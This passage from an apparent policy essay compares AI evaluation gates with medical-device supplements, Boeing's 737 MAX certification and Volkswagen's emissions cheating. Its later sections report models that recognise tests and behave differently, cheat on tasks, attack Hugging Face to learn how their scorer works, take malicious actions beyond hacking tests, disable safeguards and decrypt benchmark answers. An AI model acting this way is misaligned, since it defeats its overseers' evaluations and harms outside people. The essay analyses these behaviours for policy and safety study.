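Recalls for faulty design have been rare among hip implants as a whole, so most chains of small changes probably do no great harm. Requiring a full trial for every new screw or coating would also drive out many of the companies whose arrival Rogers measured. A cheaper remedy would be to forbid comparisons with products that have since performed badly and require direct evidence after a certain number of changes.

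### When an updated AI model is a new product

AI developers often change their models, including after training is finished. They can train a model further, fine-tune it (train it briefly on examples of a particular task), or connect it to tools such as a web browser. Every AI gate needs a rule for which of these changes require another evaluation, and published proposals for drug-style approval differ in how they define the product. A model's name is a poor guide to whether it needs another evaluation. GPT-6.1 Astra sounds like a minor update, but OpenAI held it back in September.

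The FDA already has a graduated system for changes to devices with premarket approval. The company files a supplement to its original application, and the fee and the evidence required depend on the change. Emergo by UL counted 2,210 authorized supplements in 2025, or 54 for every original approval. The last column of the table suggests rough AI counterparts.

| Supplement | Change to the device | Fee | Possible AI counterpart |
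|---|---|---|---|
| Panel-track | Significant change in design or performance, or a new use, that requires substantial clinical data | $509,386 | Letting a chat model control a computer or carry out AI research |
| 180-day | Significant change in, for example, materials, software or labeling | $95,510 | Fine-tuning on a new group of tasks |
| Real-time | Minor change | $44,571 | Correcting a recurring error |

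A rule based on the amount of further training would be easy to check, but it would miss important changes. A short fine-tuning run can undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests, and new tools can make a model far more dangerous without changing its parameters. The FDA's rule for new uses is a useful precedent because it can require new clinical data even when the device is unchanged.

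Test results could also trigger a new evaluation, provided evaluators use the right baseline. Suppose a model passes the gate with a 20% success rate on a hacking test, and the law requires a new evaluation after a rise of more than five points. The developer then releases monthly updates that each add three points. If evaluators compare each version with the previous one, the rule never applies, and after a year the model succeeds 56% of the time. If they compare it with the last version that passed a full evaluation, the second update triggers a new one. This avoids the drift of the hip implants, but only in abilities that the tests measure. A sensible rule would therefore also list changes that always require a new evaluation, such as adding tools or removing a safeguard.

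Repeating the full evaluation every two months would be impractical if each one took three months. Evaluators could instead test only what an update was likely to affect, and repeat the full evaluation at fixed intervals. Since late 2022, American law has also let device makers ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes along with the device, and then make those changes without applying again. This is useful for software that developers retrain often, and the FDA has authorized more than 1,300 AI-enabled devices. The developer of a frontier model could similarly say in advance what it intended to update, which tests it would run each time, and which results would require the model to go through the gate again.

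Somebody still has to notice when a change goes beyond the plan. In a March 2025 warning letter, the FDA said the device maker Q'Apel Medical had changed the design of its Hippo device without filing for the changes, according to BioWorld's *Medical technology, Regulatory* (2026). An evaluator of AI models would need records of each version and a way to check which one customers were using. That isn't enough for open-weight models, because anyone can fine-tune them after release and no developer will file an application. The evaluators would have to try the likely modifications themselves before the weights became public.

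An easier route for updates could also strengthen the leading AI companies more than the 510(k) route strengthens leading device makers. Under 510(k), a new device maker can cite a competitor's device as its predicate and benefit from that device's record. AI developers generally keep their best models' parameters secret, and two models with similar test scores may behave very differently in other situations, so in practice only the company that built an approved model could show that a new version was a small change from it. A newcomer would need a full evaluation for its first model unless it built on an approved open-weight model.

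## Boeing's 737 MAX and the independence of those who check

Gates for drugs and devices often gave established companies an advantage over newcomers. The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation usually works this way by design. He thought industries normally obtain their own regulation, and that the government runs it mainly for their benefit.

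### What counts as capture

Economists now call this regulatory capture, the steering of a regulator's decisions toward the regulated industry's interests and away from the public's. Stigler never used the phrase in his article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

Stigler reasoned that companies would rather be protected from new competitors than subsidized, because new competitors would claim a share of any subsidy. Limits on oil imports cost American consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, although refiners would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airline since it was created in 1938.

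He tested the theory on the weight limits that American states had set for trucks by the early 1930s. Trucks threatened railroads most on short journeys, so he expected stricter limits in states where the average rail journey was short. The data fitted this prediction, and limits were also looser where farmers owned many trucks. But limits were looser where roads were better too, as one would expect if states simply wanted to protect their roads.

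A rule can therefore benefit an industry that did nothing to bring it about. An essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article. Daniel Carpenter, who led the study of FDA deadlines, and the historian David Moss proposed a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Their test requires anyone who alleges capture to say what would serve the public, and to show that policy moved away from it toward the industry's interest and that the industry intended the shift and acted to cause it. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be without the regulation, from weak capture, which only reduces the regulation's benefit. A weakly captured gate still benefits the public, which is a reason to repair it rather than remove it.

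Carpenter had already shown in *Protection without Capture* (2004) why results alone can mislead. He modeled a regulator that learns more about a drug as data accumulate. Approving a dangerous drug damages its reputation, but patients press it to approve new treatments. That pressure is strong for the first drug against a disease, so the regulator accepts less evidence. By the fifth drug, patients have alternatives and the regulator can wait for more. Early entrants therefore win approval faster even though nobody has improperly influenced the regulator.

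Stern found the reverse for medical devices, where the first company had to discover what evidence the FDA wanted. An AI regulator might also be hardest on the first model with a dangerous new ability.

### How Boeing came to check its own aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner's design before airlines can carry passengers in it. The agency has never had enough engineers to examine every part, so for decades it has let manufacturers' employees do some of the work on its behalf. From 2009 Boeing had its own unit for this. The company selected and managed the unit's roughly 1,500 members, and a few dozen FAA employees oversaw them. There was a good argument for this arrangement, since Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best and flying had become steadily safer.

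In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of the 737's main competitor. When American Airlines prepared to place a large order for it the following summer, Boeing gave up on designing a new aircraft and chose to put new engines on the 737 instead. The 737 MAX was the twelfth derivative of the original, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). The first 737 was certified in 1967. As with hip implants, reviewers of a derivative concentrate on what has changed.

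Airlines wanted an aircraft that their pilots could fly without expensive retraining. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Any new feature that pilots had to learn about therefore threatened the sale.

The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some maneuvers. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. The first version acted only in rare high-speed maneuvers and could move the tail by 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees, repeatedly, based on a single sensor's reading.

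The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation, is the fullest account of what the FAA knew and when. The main events were these:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS acted by mistake, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA.
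- In 2013 Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function would mean more certification work and more training. They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed.
- In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who consented did not know about the more powerful version.
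- On March 8, 2017, the FAA certified the aircraft.
- In October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed 13 minutes after takeoff and killed all 189 people aboard. FAA analysts then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.
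- In March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after six minutes and killed all 157 aboard, bringing the total to 346.

JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) gives the committee's explanation, which includes production pressure, faulty assumptions, a culture of concealment and "conflicted" representatives. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents who represented the FAA reported undue pressure. These employees worked under Boeing managers, and a bad finding would delay Boeing's schedule.

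By Carpenter and Moss's test, only part of this was capture. Boeing deceived the regulator when it withheld the simulator result, which is different from capturing it. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury acquitted the one prosecutors charged. The committee found better evidence of capture in two cases where FAA managers overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favor, one about the MAX's rudder cables and the other about lightning protection on the larger 787. Manufacturers had also lobbied for more delegation, and Congress expanded it in October 2018, the month of the first crash. At worst this was weak capture, since hardly anyone thinks passengers would be safer without certification.

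The shortcut also failed commercially. Foreign regulators, which had largely relied on the FAA's judgment, grounded the MAX before the FAA did. The American grounding lasted 20 months, probably far longer than a proper review of MCAS would have taken, and the crisis cost Boeing about $20 billion. But when Boeing's managers took the shortcut, a disaster was only a possibility, and they faced an immediate loss of orders to Airbus.

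### The 2020 reform, and what Boeing has regained

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including software that moves the controls without the pilot's input. The FAA approves each employee whom a company picks to represent the agency, and can penalize managers who interfere with those employees. It must also check a company's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions that depend on those assumptions.

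Congress kept delegation because the FAA still couldn't do all the work itself. An expert panel that the law created reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganized its unit but that some of the unit's members still had reason to fear retaliation.

Boeing did temporarily lose a different power, that of making the final check on newly built aircraft and issuing their airworthiness certificates. The FAA took this over for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, and kept both after a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight in January 2024. From September 29, 2025, Boeing could again issue certificates for some of these aircraft, alternating weeks with the FAA. The FAA had also renewed Boeing's wider authority for three years from June 2025. Alternating is a sensible way to return authority, because FAA inspectors can compare the aircraft Boeing passed with those they passed themselves.

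### METR's assessment of Anthropic

An AI evaluator depends on the company it judges even more than the FAA does. Outsiders have time to learn about airliner designs, which stay in production for decades, but AI companies replace their best models within months and keep the details of training secret. The most ambitious attempt so far to overcome this dependence took place at Anthropic in 2026.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models, tried to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Over eleven weeks from mid-August, METR's staff did the equivalent of two and a half full-time jobs at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic showed them data on each stage of training, computing power, headcount, staff use of AI, test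 scores of unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the access the company began giving METR as "employee-like", but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

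METR published its findings on November 5. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The table compares the recent rate of improvement with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Recent rate, as a multiple of the earlier one |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment, for well-specified tasks | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
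| Index scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index scores with other developers' models included | 1.4 |

The lower figure in the last row could mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, making the later rise look too steep. It could also mean that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The benchmarks are becoming too easy for the best models, and success on well-specified tasks may not carry over to messier work.

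METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. AI could not yet independently make major contributions to the most important parts of training, but researchers reported "signs of life". METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

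These findings matter for a gate because Anthropic's own public account had been milder. In August the company said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a fuller, unpublished version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outsider with access to both versions could see that the answer depended on whether a very uncertain estimate fell above or below a threshold.

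### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report without METR's consent. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information was confidential and could speed up other AI developers.

METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted evidence. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) therefore includes a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. The redacted evidence includes important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely but acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.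 The redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

METR also reported that, midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on the subject. The check would have been particularly useful for pacing, because a limit on capability research is of little use if nobody outside the company can measure it.

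A British House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the full report on November 27. Pip White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4. She accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Liam Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that commercial secrecy is a reason not to publish material but does not rule out showing it to a committee in private.

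Byrne's argument is stronger, at least in principle. Anthropic has a real reason to redact, because publishing a method that doubles a company's rate of progress could make every rival in a race faster. But that reason does not apply to a reader who can keep the secret, and drug and aviation regulators routinely see commercial secrets. A parliamentary committee may be less able to protect them than a specialist agency, though a secure reading room might solve this practical problem.

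The FAA had the power to stop the MAX, but Boeing's employees controlled much of what it learned, whereas METR learned a great deal but had no power to stop anything.

METR has shown that it will criticize a company that gives it access. In May 2026 it found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small and loosely worded staff survey. Anthropic had the power to veto METR's October review of another part of the August report but made no redactions, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Still, METR said that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. Another company can also choose an evaluator that is less critical.

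### Ways to protect independence, and their costs

Even well-known public testers currently depend on a company's invitation. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). Government testers with a legal right of entry would not need an invitation, but the government would have to pay for secure facilities and scarce specialists. It would also have to protect the testers from its own politicians, who may want a particular company to win. Public employees can also side with a company against their own engineers, as the FAA's managers did.

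If private auditors do the work, someone other than the company could assign them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this on pollution audits in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported illegal emissions as legal. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and the factories reduced their pollution.

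The Gujarat result is the best evidence for any of these remedies, but AI would be a harder setting. Two competent evaluators may disagree about a model, whereas anyone can repeat a measurement of chimney smoke. Qualified AI evaluators are also scarce, so random assignment could send a weak team to the most dangerous model. Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. Besides METR, it has engaged SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, which also has a business helping clients use Anthropic's models. A body that assigned evaluators could rule out such conflicts.

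Evaluators who stay for years may adopt the company's view. Amodei models embedded evaluators on bank supervisors, and a 2009 review of supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York quoted an employee who had seen capture "set in" within three weeks. Rotating evaluators limits this risk but also loses knowledge, a serious loss when a team needs much of an eleven-week visit to learn how a company trains its models. Replacing half of a team at a time would preserve more of that knowledge.

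Job offers can compromise an evaluator as easily as friendship can. One member of the METR team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Officials face similar questions. In a House of Commons letter (2026), the science committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, objected to Matt Clifford's plan to keep chairing a British public research agency while taking a senior post at Anthropic. Barring evaluators for a year or two from joining companies they have evaluated would help, but it would deter some good candidates from becoming evaluators.

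Higher pay could offset that. The US government's general pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year, though Congress lets several financial regulators pay more. Adding $300,000 to the salaries of 50 AI evaluators would cost $15 million a year, far less than training a frontier model. The raise would still not match the shares that AI companies give their best researchers. Other civil servants might resent it, and it would not reduce pressure from the evaluators' superiors.

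Requiring evaluators to disclose redactions is the easiest remedy. At Anthropic, it let everyone know what kind of evidence is missing, but it doesn't make that evidence checkable. It would also help if a second team, not chosen by the company, read the full version and stated publicly whether it supports the conclusions. Each extra reader increases the risk of a leak, so the number of readers would have to stay small.

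A gate that can hold back a model probably needs assigned evaluators and a government body that can see everything they see. A levy on all large developers could pay for them. Developers would owe it whatever the evaluators found, just as drug companies owe the FDA's application fees whether or not a drug is approved.

### Do the leading companies want gates to keep rivals out?

Stigler expected every industry with enough political influence to seek control over entry. Sacks likewise accused Anthropic and OpenAI of wanting a cartel. The two companies could best afford to comply with common rules, and they would help write the first standards because few others know enough to do so. Strict rules on open-weight release would also restrict some of their cheapest competitors.

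Shared limits on speed could also protect the leading developers by preserving their lead. Byrne told Anthropic that its reasons for withholding the METR evidence reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition before public safety.

But the proposals would also heavily burden the companies that support them. According to White, Amodei's latest principles include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. METR estimates that most of Anthropic's acceleration now comes from AI, so the limit would restrict something that benefits the company greatly. A company interested only in excluding newcomers would do better with a gate that was expensive to enter and easy for its own models to pass, and it would have no reason to propose a compute threshold that exempts most newcomers.

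The supporters are also more varied than the charge suggests. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, lists among the signatories of the July letter on pacing the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, a company founded only in 2024, and leading scientists from Google and OpenAI. Many signatories own shares in AI companies, so signing doesn't prove they are disinterested, and some probably want both safety and an advantage.

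In his later view of Stigler, Sam Peltzman holds that a rule can protect health or safety and still weaken competition. He argues this of drug approval and of the American banking reforms after the 2008 crisis, which led many smaller banks to close. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes this view as a less absolute version of Stigler's theory. A company's support for a gate is therefore weak evidence about whether the gate would serve the public.

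The text of a rule is better evidence. Lawmakers should be suspicious if it exempts models already on sale, makes one company's internal methods the standard, lets developers choose their evaluators, or allows a pass to be used as a defense in court. A rule would be a poor way to keep rivals out if it set fees according to size, required its tests to be published, and applied the hardest tests to the leaders' newest internal models, whatever its supporters hope to gain.

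## Volkswagen's diesel cars and AI models that recognise tests

Boeing withheld facts about MCAS from the officials who certified the 737 MAX, whereas Volkswagen deceived its regulators through the product itself, building diesel cars that ran cleanly only during tests. Volkswagen's method is an example of gate-gaming, which means passing an evaluation by means that do not make the product safer. Independent evaluators do not protect against it, because they can run the right test honestly and still get a misleading result.

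### Clean in the laboratory

Car makers must certify to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that their vehicles meet emission standards, and they cannot sell a vehicle in the United States without the agency's certificate, according to *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, a notice from California's air regulator, CARB.

The official test took place indoors, where the car stood on rollers and followed a published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's software checked for signs of the test, including the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. It turned the emission controls fully on when the signs matched the test and turned them down in normal driving.

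EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that about 590,000 cars in the United States were affected, from model years 2009 to 2016. Those with the smaller engine emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, and those with the larger engine emitted up to nine times the permitted amount. Volkswagen estimated that about 11 million of its cars worldwide had the software.

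Outside researchers found the problem in 2014, when a West Virginia University team working with the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation put portable measuring equipment in diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the emissions limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. These results raised the questions that led regulators to the software, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*.

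Volkswagen first blamed technical faults and recalled cars to correct them, but California's tests of the recalled cars found little improvement. In September 2015 the company admitted what it had done, after regulators made clear they would not certify its 2016 diesels without an explanation. Regulators had this leverage because a car maker needs new certificates every year, so Volkswagen still had to pass the gate it had gamed for years.

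A week after formally accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told all car makers that it would add tests to look for such software, but not what those tests would be, as reported in Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. In September 2017 the European Union began requiring a road test for new car models as well as the laboratory test. At first a car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, partly because road measurements are less exact, so the new test caught the worst excesses first and enforced the full standard later.

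In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil penalties. The EPA approved the first modification to repair the cars that same month, 16 months after accusing the company, and was still approving others in July 2018.

In terms of the model by Armstrong and colleagues, Volkswagen chose a low level of safety while appearing to meet the required minimum. Rivals that obeyed the standard paid for emissions controls that worked all the time. If some developers game a gate, the gate mainly slows down those who don't.

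### Tuning to a known test and trying again

AI developers can game a test without hidden software. They can train a model on material that resembles the test, or build many versions and submit only the one that scores best. A limit based on training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, would encourage similar tuning.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by letting people vote between two anonymous answers. It found that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

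To measure the effect of luck, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. In a separate experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's final training from zero to 70%. Its win rate on a test similar to the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes in the ranking, but that doesn't explain why identical copies got different scores.

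Selection works the same way at a safety gate, although Chatbot Arena measures what people like and a gate would usually have a pass mark instead of a ranking. If an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, the chance that ten independent versions all fail is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. In general, if each independent version passes with probability p, the chance that at least one of n versions passes is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

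| Versions submitted | Chance that at least one unsafe version passes | Chance per version that would keep the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 64% | 0.3% |
| 27 | 75% | 0.2% |

Versions of the same model tend to share its faults, so in practice their results are not independent and the chance of passing rises more slowly with repeated attempts. But a developer that learns from each failure what the evaluators are looking for could do better than luck. Repeated attempts are not always a sign of gaming, because the gate is meant to get developers to repair faults and try again.

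### Abilities that evaluators miss

A dangerous model can also pass because evaluators fail to draw out what it can do. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems for an OpenAI model that was already on sale. Its score on one set of problems rose from 18% to 79%, revealing an ability that earlier testers had missed because of how they worded their prompts.

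Today's evaluators know that trick, but their tests can be too easy or too short. METR (2026) tried to set a quick upper limit on the capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 by giving it 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model did too well for the tasks to provide a limit, and METR said it would need to develop more hard ones. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgement partly on general trends and information from Anthropic. When METR examined Mythos 5.2 in September, it again relied on Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher, as well as test results.

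A model's failure at a task shows only that one group of evaluators could not get it to succeed with the time and tools they had. Users may have months, better tools and a strong reason to keep trying. Evaluators can allow for this by setting the limit well below the level they consider dangerous. The size of that margin is a guess, and a wide margin will hold back some harmless models.

### Models that recognize a test

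Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, is the closest counterpart to Volkswagen's software. Nobody has to program it, because a model that gets better at inferring its situation from text will also get better at noticing that a task looks artificial.

Researchers often measure how well a model recognises tests by showing it records of conversations and asking which come from tests. They report the AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and telling them apart perfectly gives 1. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues tried nine frontier models on 1,000 records. The best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks in which the model acted as an agent.

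*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer tests and 12 newer models, which scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each closed model family, the newest model scored highest. In order of release, Anthropic's three models scored 0.76, 0.88 and 0.89, OpenAI's three 0.78, 0.80 and 0.83, and Google's two 0.76 and 0.87. The open-weight models scored 0.78 to 0.81. The strongest models in the study date from early 2026, so current ones may well score higher.

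Li and colleagues regard these numbers as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, because the question itself raises the possibility of a test. They also found that records written by Claude models looked more like real use to every model that judged them. The choice of records can therefore change which model seems most aware.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also found the distinction between tests and real use in the internal activity of all six models it examined, with an AUROC above 0.7. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

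Some models also mention in their reasoning that they might be in a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of Apollo's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same level of effort. The figure rose to 50.6% when Astra reasoned for as long as it could. Astra rarely misbehaved in these tests, but Apollo had only three days and considered this weak evidence of how the model really tends to behave.

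Recognising a test matters for a gate only if it changes what the model does, and there is less evidence of that, and it is less consistent. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. When a sentence at the start said the task belonged to a benchmark, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. Of the results here, this one is the most like what Volkswagen's cars did, but it comes from a couple of days' work on a single artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

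Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit records, compared with 32% to 36% for earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic reported neither the size of the effect nor whether it made the model behave better or worse. The objection is fair, since a regulator can't work out from the percentage alone how to adjust the test results.

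Models can even behave worse in tests. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' responses to warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests with their responses in similar real work. All six did better in real work. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its performance if the description was correct and harmed it if wrong. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might continue despite a warning that it would heed in real work.

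Evaluators therefore can't apply a standard correction for evaluation awareness. Test results may be too favourable for one model and too unfavourable for another, and a single version change seems to have altered the effect in Anthropic's Fable models. Volkswagen's engineers could explain what their software did, but nobody can yet find the rule an AI model follows by reading its parameters.

### Agents that studied their own scoring

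The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of hacking ability. METR and the research group Redwood Research investigated about a week of their activity, using some 1,300 records supplied by OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes the findings. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep separate cooperated on cheating, and about 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could get it to accept their cheating. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks or access to shared resources.

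Volkswagen's engineers knew the emissions test from its published rules, whereas OpenAI's agents tried to discover unpublished rules and harmed an outside company in the process. A misleading result could occur without anyone at OpenAI wanting one. The investigators did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, and most of the activity came from an unreleased and unusually persistent model, so the numbers are weak evidence of how ordinary models behave.

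After the incident, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model would go beyond its authorized target when given a very hard or impossible task. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its public service, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI also reported in the system card that Astra reasoned about its grading far more in this test than in simulated everyday work, mostly about whether the task was deliberately impossible. This weakens the result, although it doesn't show that Astra recognized the trap.

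Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) then gave Astra a different set of simulated hacking challenges. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra took malicious actions outside its task in 60 of 499 attempts, or 12%. When the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so AISI does not know whether it would act the same way in a real one. Even so, a regulator who had seen only OpenAI's 0% result would have formed a very different view of the model.

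### Remedies and their limits

Before they see any results, evaluators could file the list of tests, the pass marks and the exact version of the model with a government body. Neither they nor the developer could then quietly drop an awkward test or lower the standard, as the FDA did for Aduhelm. Because nobody can predict every ability a new model may have, evaluators would need the right to add tests, but not to remove them. Developers could train for the tests if the list were public, so it should stay sealed until the decision.

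A gate can also require developers to report every attempt. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena permanently publish every score and limit each company to, for example, three versions in testing at a time. Three attempts would still give the unsafe model in the earlier calculation a 14% chance of passing, so evaluators would have to make the test stricter as attempts accumulate. A harder problem is that a developer can rehearse in private and submit once, and an official count would miss the rehearsals unless evaluators could see the company's internal records, as METR partly could at Anthropic. A strict limit might also discourage companies from submitting models early, when faults are easiest to repair, so it would be better to require them to explain what they changed between attempts.

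Keeping test questions secret makes it harder for developers to prepare their models for them. Open-weight models looked several months closer to the frontier on public questions than on private ones. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) also describes cases in which the model worked out which public benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. But testing a model on its developer's servers exposes the questions to the developer, so evaluators need a steady supply of new ones. Constantly changing the questions makes it difficult to tell whether this year's model is safer than last year's.

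A secret test may still look like a test. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) compared artificial audits directly with genuine use and measured how often the audits seemed more realistic, with 50% meaning that the two were indistinguishable. Giving the automated auditor real instructions, tools and code raised the figure from 4.6% to 32.8%, but most of the audits remained recognisable. The extra realism did not significantly change how often the models cheated, which suggests that recognition had little effect on cheating in those audits.

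Realistic tests can also be dangerous. In one of its hacking tests, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 real internet access, which was then its normal practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. AISI no longer enables internet access as standard. Researchers could measure Volkswagens' exhaust on the road without much danger to anyone, but a fully realistic test of a hacking model may do the harm that the gate is meant to prevent.

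The closest equivalent to the road test that exposed Volkswagen is a comparison of a model's behavior in tests with its behavior in use. OpenAI had Sol and Astra each continue 54,218 past tasks that its staff had given to coding agents, starting from the same point and using simulated tools. An automatic monitor found serious misbehavior, such as disabling a safeguard without permission, in 73 of Sol's continuations and 34 of Astra's. Astra's reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 0.76% in the original work. When OpenAI excluded cases in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehavior than Sol. This is better evidence of progress than a test built around an obvious temptation.

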